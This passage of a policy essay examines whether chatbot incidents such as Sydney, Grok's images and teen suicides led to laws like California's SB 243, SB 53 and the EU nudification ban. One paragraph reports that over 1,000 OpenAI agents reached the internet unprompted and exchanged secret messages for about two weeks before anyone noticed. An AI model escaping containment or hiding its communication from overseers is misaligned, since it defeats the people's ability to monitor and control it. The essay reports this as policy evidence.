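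In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their plans, security measures and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Developers did not need permission to train a model. The order's stated reasons included fraud, discrimination, disinformation and national security, and it cited no chatbot incident. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

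California's SB 1047 went further and would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers. The bill did not require a licence. Developers would have assessed their own models, and the attorney general could have sued them for breaches. The bill's findings concerned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and again did not mention chatbot incidents.

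Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The chatbot incidents support him on this point, although the bill was meant to prevent other harms. SB 53, the lighter law that California passed a year later, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

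By then the companies had changed their position. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman and Smith urged senators in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach to AI. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called the change an "about-face". The change counts against the theory that licensing was a scheme to keep out competitors, since the companies stopped supporting it when they had more competitors than before. It also shows that their support in 2023 was not a lasting commitment.

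### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most drastic proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The draft text (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) begins its findings with warnings from experts and industry leaders. The moratorium is a blunt form of compute oversight because it would restrict computing power for medical research as much as for chatbots. It also would not affect existing data centres or the products already running in them.

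On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

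The bill defines superintelligence by capability instead of compute, which avoids the problem of a compute threshold becoming outdated. But the definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban could therefore apply to a product already in use.

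The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence did not rely on chatbot incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites AI systems that hacked into other companies and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also describes a July 2026 discovery that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

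The July incident is much better evidence for licensing than Sydney or Grok. The agents were running inside the company, so a licence for public release would not have applied, but a development licence could have required OpenAI to prove in advance that it could contain and monitor them. That condition might have prevented or shortened the incident. The incident does not support a permanent ban, because a simple duty to contain and monitor agents might have had the same effect.

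OpenAI's leaders then moved back towards limits. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that laboratories could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer because they had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

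On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles a series of licences, except that the laboratories would set the limits by agreement.

Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

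perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. If it assigned every correct token a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity would be 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Unlike compute, perplexity measures how well the finished model predicts text, so a company could not evade the limit by using a more efficient training method.

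Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

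Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit that companies can meet while building more dangerous systems could be worse than no limit. The chatbot incidents cannot settle this dispute, because neither a longer conversation with Sydney nor a new instruction to Grok would have changed the underlying model's perplexity.

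## Which laws changed after the incidents

Chatbot incidents clearly changed the law at least twice. Grok's altered photographs led the EU to ban AI "nudification", and the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot led California to regulate companion chatbots. The Sydney incident and Grok's antisemitic posts appear to have changed no law. Legislators passed broad rules for frontier models in the same period but relied on other evidence.

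As with campaigners' proposals, a mention of an incident in a bill or law is only weak evidence that the incident led to the change. The evidence is much stronger if the text also addresses what went wrong and the bill or clause did not exist before the incident. The lack of a mention is also weak evidence against a connection. For example, EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, and these usually describe a problem in general terms without naming a company.

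### The EU ban on nudification

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments meant to make the AI Act easier to apply and less burdensome (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. X released Grok's image editor less than six weeks later.

On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre right to the far left, cited Grok in a call to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) adds that the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline to review the Act's list of banned practices. Spain proposed a ban the same month. In La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Spanish government traces its proposal to the controversy over Grok's nude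 images of women and minors.

The ban met some resistance. The lead MEPs left it out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the whole package, and Slovenia, which supported Spain, warned against duplicating existing law (Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026)). On 11 March, the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes, which partly answered Slovenia's concern (The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*).

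Parliament then made the ban a condition of any deal, and negotiators reached one on 7 May. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Nudifying tools had existed for years without being banned, so Grok is very likely the reason for the timing.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from offering an AI system intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans them from offering a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Grok's image editor belongs in the second category, although the recitals that justify the ban do not name Grok. The ban applies to AI systems rather than platforms, so it should also cover the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom could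 not investigate under British law.

The ban covers realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity and of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, but not partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis, so a company could probably still offer a tool that makes them without breaching the ban. The ban probably does not cover the AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie either, which had recently brought the issue back into the news when Soares (2026) wrote *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Data protection law may still help the people in such pictures.

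Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but many countries were not ready to impose them. Soares found in June that only eight member states had designated an authority to supervise the market. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

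Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The picture did not show a real person, so the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators could test such sites legally with photographs donated for the purpose.

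### Whose agenda the ban served

The ban addresses a harm that ethics researchers had warned about for years, but many groups that share their concerns opposed the law that contained it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others, urged MEPs to reject the whole package because it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover AI used in areas such as employment, education and policing, where ethics researchers have documented much of the discrimination they study. Many of the duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

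EDRi also argued that legislators had rushed the ban. The AI Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions, which would have allowed proper consultation, including with the people most affected. A badly drafted ban could harm sex workers and lead companies to remove lawful sexual content. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for the ban to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards, and the final text comes close to that for general-purpose tools.

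These critics have a good point about the package. Someone wrongly rejected by an employer's software gains nothing from a ban on nudification and has to wait longer for the high-risk rules. But the Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so the scandal did not cause it. Had the scandal not happened, the EU would probably still have adopted the delay, but without the ban.

The ban also adopts part of the safety agenda by requiring, in effect, something like pre-deployment evaluation for one kind of misbehaviour. Safeguards count as adequate only if they demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, which a company can hardly demonstrate without testing. The recitals allow testers to try to produce child abuse material to check that a system complies, where national law provides a defence.

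### Deepfake laws that predate Grok

The UK Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, before the Grok scandal. The Act created an offence of making intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent, but the government had not yet brought it into force when the scandal broke. The government sped this up in mid-January 2026, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The scandal affected when the offence took effect but not what it covers. The offence mainly targets people who make or request the images, whereas the EU ban mainly targets companies that offer the tools.

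In the United States, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, seven months before X released the editor. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request, but this duty began only in May 2026, so it was not yet in force when Grok altered women's pictures in January.

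### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243 responds to an incident at least as clearly as the EU ban does. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker proposed the bill in January 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, recounts Setzer's last conversations with the chatbot. In it, Padilla cites the death of "a teenager in Florida" as evidence of how dangerous the technology can be for children. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings.

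The law requires companies to have a procedure for stopping their companion chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and for referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. These duties address much of what Garcia alleged. But Garcia also alleged that the app did not check ages, and a company that does not know a user's age can avoid the duties towards children.

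The April version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits and barred chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. According to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), later amendments removed the audits and significantly narrowed the other requirements. Technology groups opposed the bill, and so did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that considered parts of it unconstitutional limits on speech. Apart from the missing audits, the final law resembles the ethics agenda. It keeps annual reports on suicidal thoughts, starting in July 2027, and lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

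SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the bill attracted much more support after a second death, that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide at length. The Senate passed the first version by 28 votes to 5 in June 2025. Padilla wrote to colleagues about Raine in August, and the Senate passed the final version by 33 to 3 in September. Raine's death may have helped the bill, but the bill had also become much weaker by September, which could explain the extra votes just as well.

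Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 but did not sign a bill that child advocates considered more protective, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2026, legislators passed stricter rules called Adam's Law (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). That September, Newsom signed child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Microsoft had also limited the length of chats to control its Sydney chatbot, but California's limits are meant to protect children.

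### Frontier laws and the evidence behind them

The EU's rules for general-purpose models show no sign of Sydney's influence. In December 2022, two months before Microsoft released the chatbot, member states had already agreed on a position that covered general-purpose AI. The tougher rules that negotiators added in 2023 were more likely a response to ChatGPT's sudden popularity. The AI Act's recitals justify the strictest duties by citing dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination, but they mention no chatbot incident. Grok's antisemitic posts came a year after the Act became law, and too late to shape the code of practice for these models.

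California's SB 53 was probably not a response to Grok's July 2025 posts, although Newsom signed it less than three months after them. Its findings rely on the principles of the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom had requested in September 2024 and received three weeks before the posts. That report's executive summary mentions no chatbot incident. It recommends basing policy on simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harms. SB 53's focus on catastrophes also fits Grok's posts poorly. New York's RAISE Act was already under debate when the California report appeared, before Grok's posts.

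Bing's errors provoked demands for regulation, including the pause in releases that Marcus and Rempel Garner proposed, but no law can be traced to the errors. The lobbying group NetChoice, whose members include Microsoft's rival Google, had feared otherwise. In March 2023, its *Bing's Issues Aren't Funny, They're Dangerous* warned that Bing's mistakes might "spawn bad regulation" and lead regulators to "smother" AI with restrictions. NetChoice was less concerned about Sydney's threats and declarations of love than about everyday errors. In its examples, Bing recommended a care home 56 miles from the requested town, mistook the size of a car's boot for its horsepower, and suggested a baby spoon without the safety feature the user had asked for.

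### From incident to law

The months in the table run from when the incident became public to when the law was adopted or, for the British offence, to when the government decided to speed it up.

| Incident | Early official response | Law | Months | Agenda it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | None found | None | – | – |
| Sydney, February 2023 | None found | None | – | – |
| Sewell Setzer's death, public from October 2024 | Bill in California, January 2025 | SB 243, October 2025 | 12 | Ethics, without the audits |
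| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Turkish court order, 9 July | None | – | – |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Ofcom contacts X, 5 January 2026 | EU ban, adopted July 2026 | About 6 | Mostly ethics, with an implied duty to test |
| Grok's images, from December 2025 | The same | British offence of making intimate deepfakes, passed in June 2025 | Less than 1 | Ethics |

The incidents that changed the law had identifiable victims, and legislators could describe the harmful product in a few lines. Garcia could tell a committee what had happened to her son. Neither Sydney's threats nor Grok's antisemitic posts gave anyone a comparable injury to describe. If this pattern holds, incidents will probably lead to narrow rules against particular harms rather than to licences or compute thresholds, which address dangers that have no victims yet.

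Two laws are a small sample, and the EU ban had the unusual advantage of being part of the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. The Omnibus's supporters wanted to finish before the high-risk duties began in August 2026. A ban in its own bill might have taken years.

Lobbying affected what the laws required more than whether they passed. Children's groups campaigned for the EU ban, and Eurochild (2026) cited a global call to ban nudifying tools, but such campaigns had not succeeded before the Grok incident. California's SB 243 passed despite opposition from technology groups, but without its toughest parts. Companies also saw some benefit in helping to write the next rules. In 2026 OpenAI agreed on chatbot safeguards with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*. The safeguards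 included audits, which legislators had removed from SB 243.

Elections may also have helped these laws pass. The California Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 votes to 1, which suggests that few members wanted to defend voting against a child protection bill. But politicians face elections with or without chatbot incidents, so elections cannot explain why they chose these subjects.

Other AI events probably matter more for the safety agenda. When negotiators agreed on the EU ban in May 2026, a group of MEPs warned that EU law was poorly equipped for the most capable AI tools, which companies were then offering only to selected users. They wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency to be able to evaluate these tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of a Politico report. Their concern came from what the new models could do, not from a chatbot incident.
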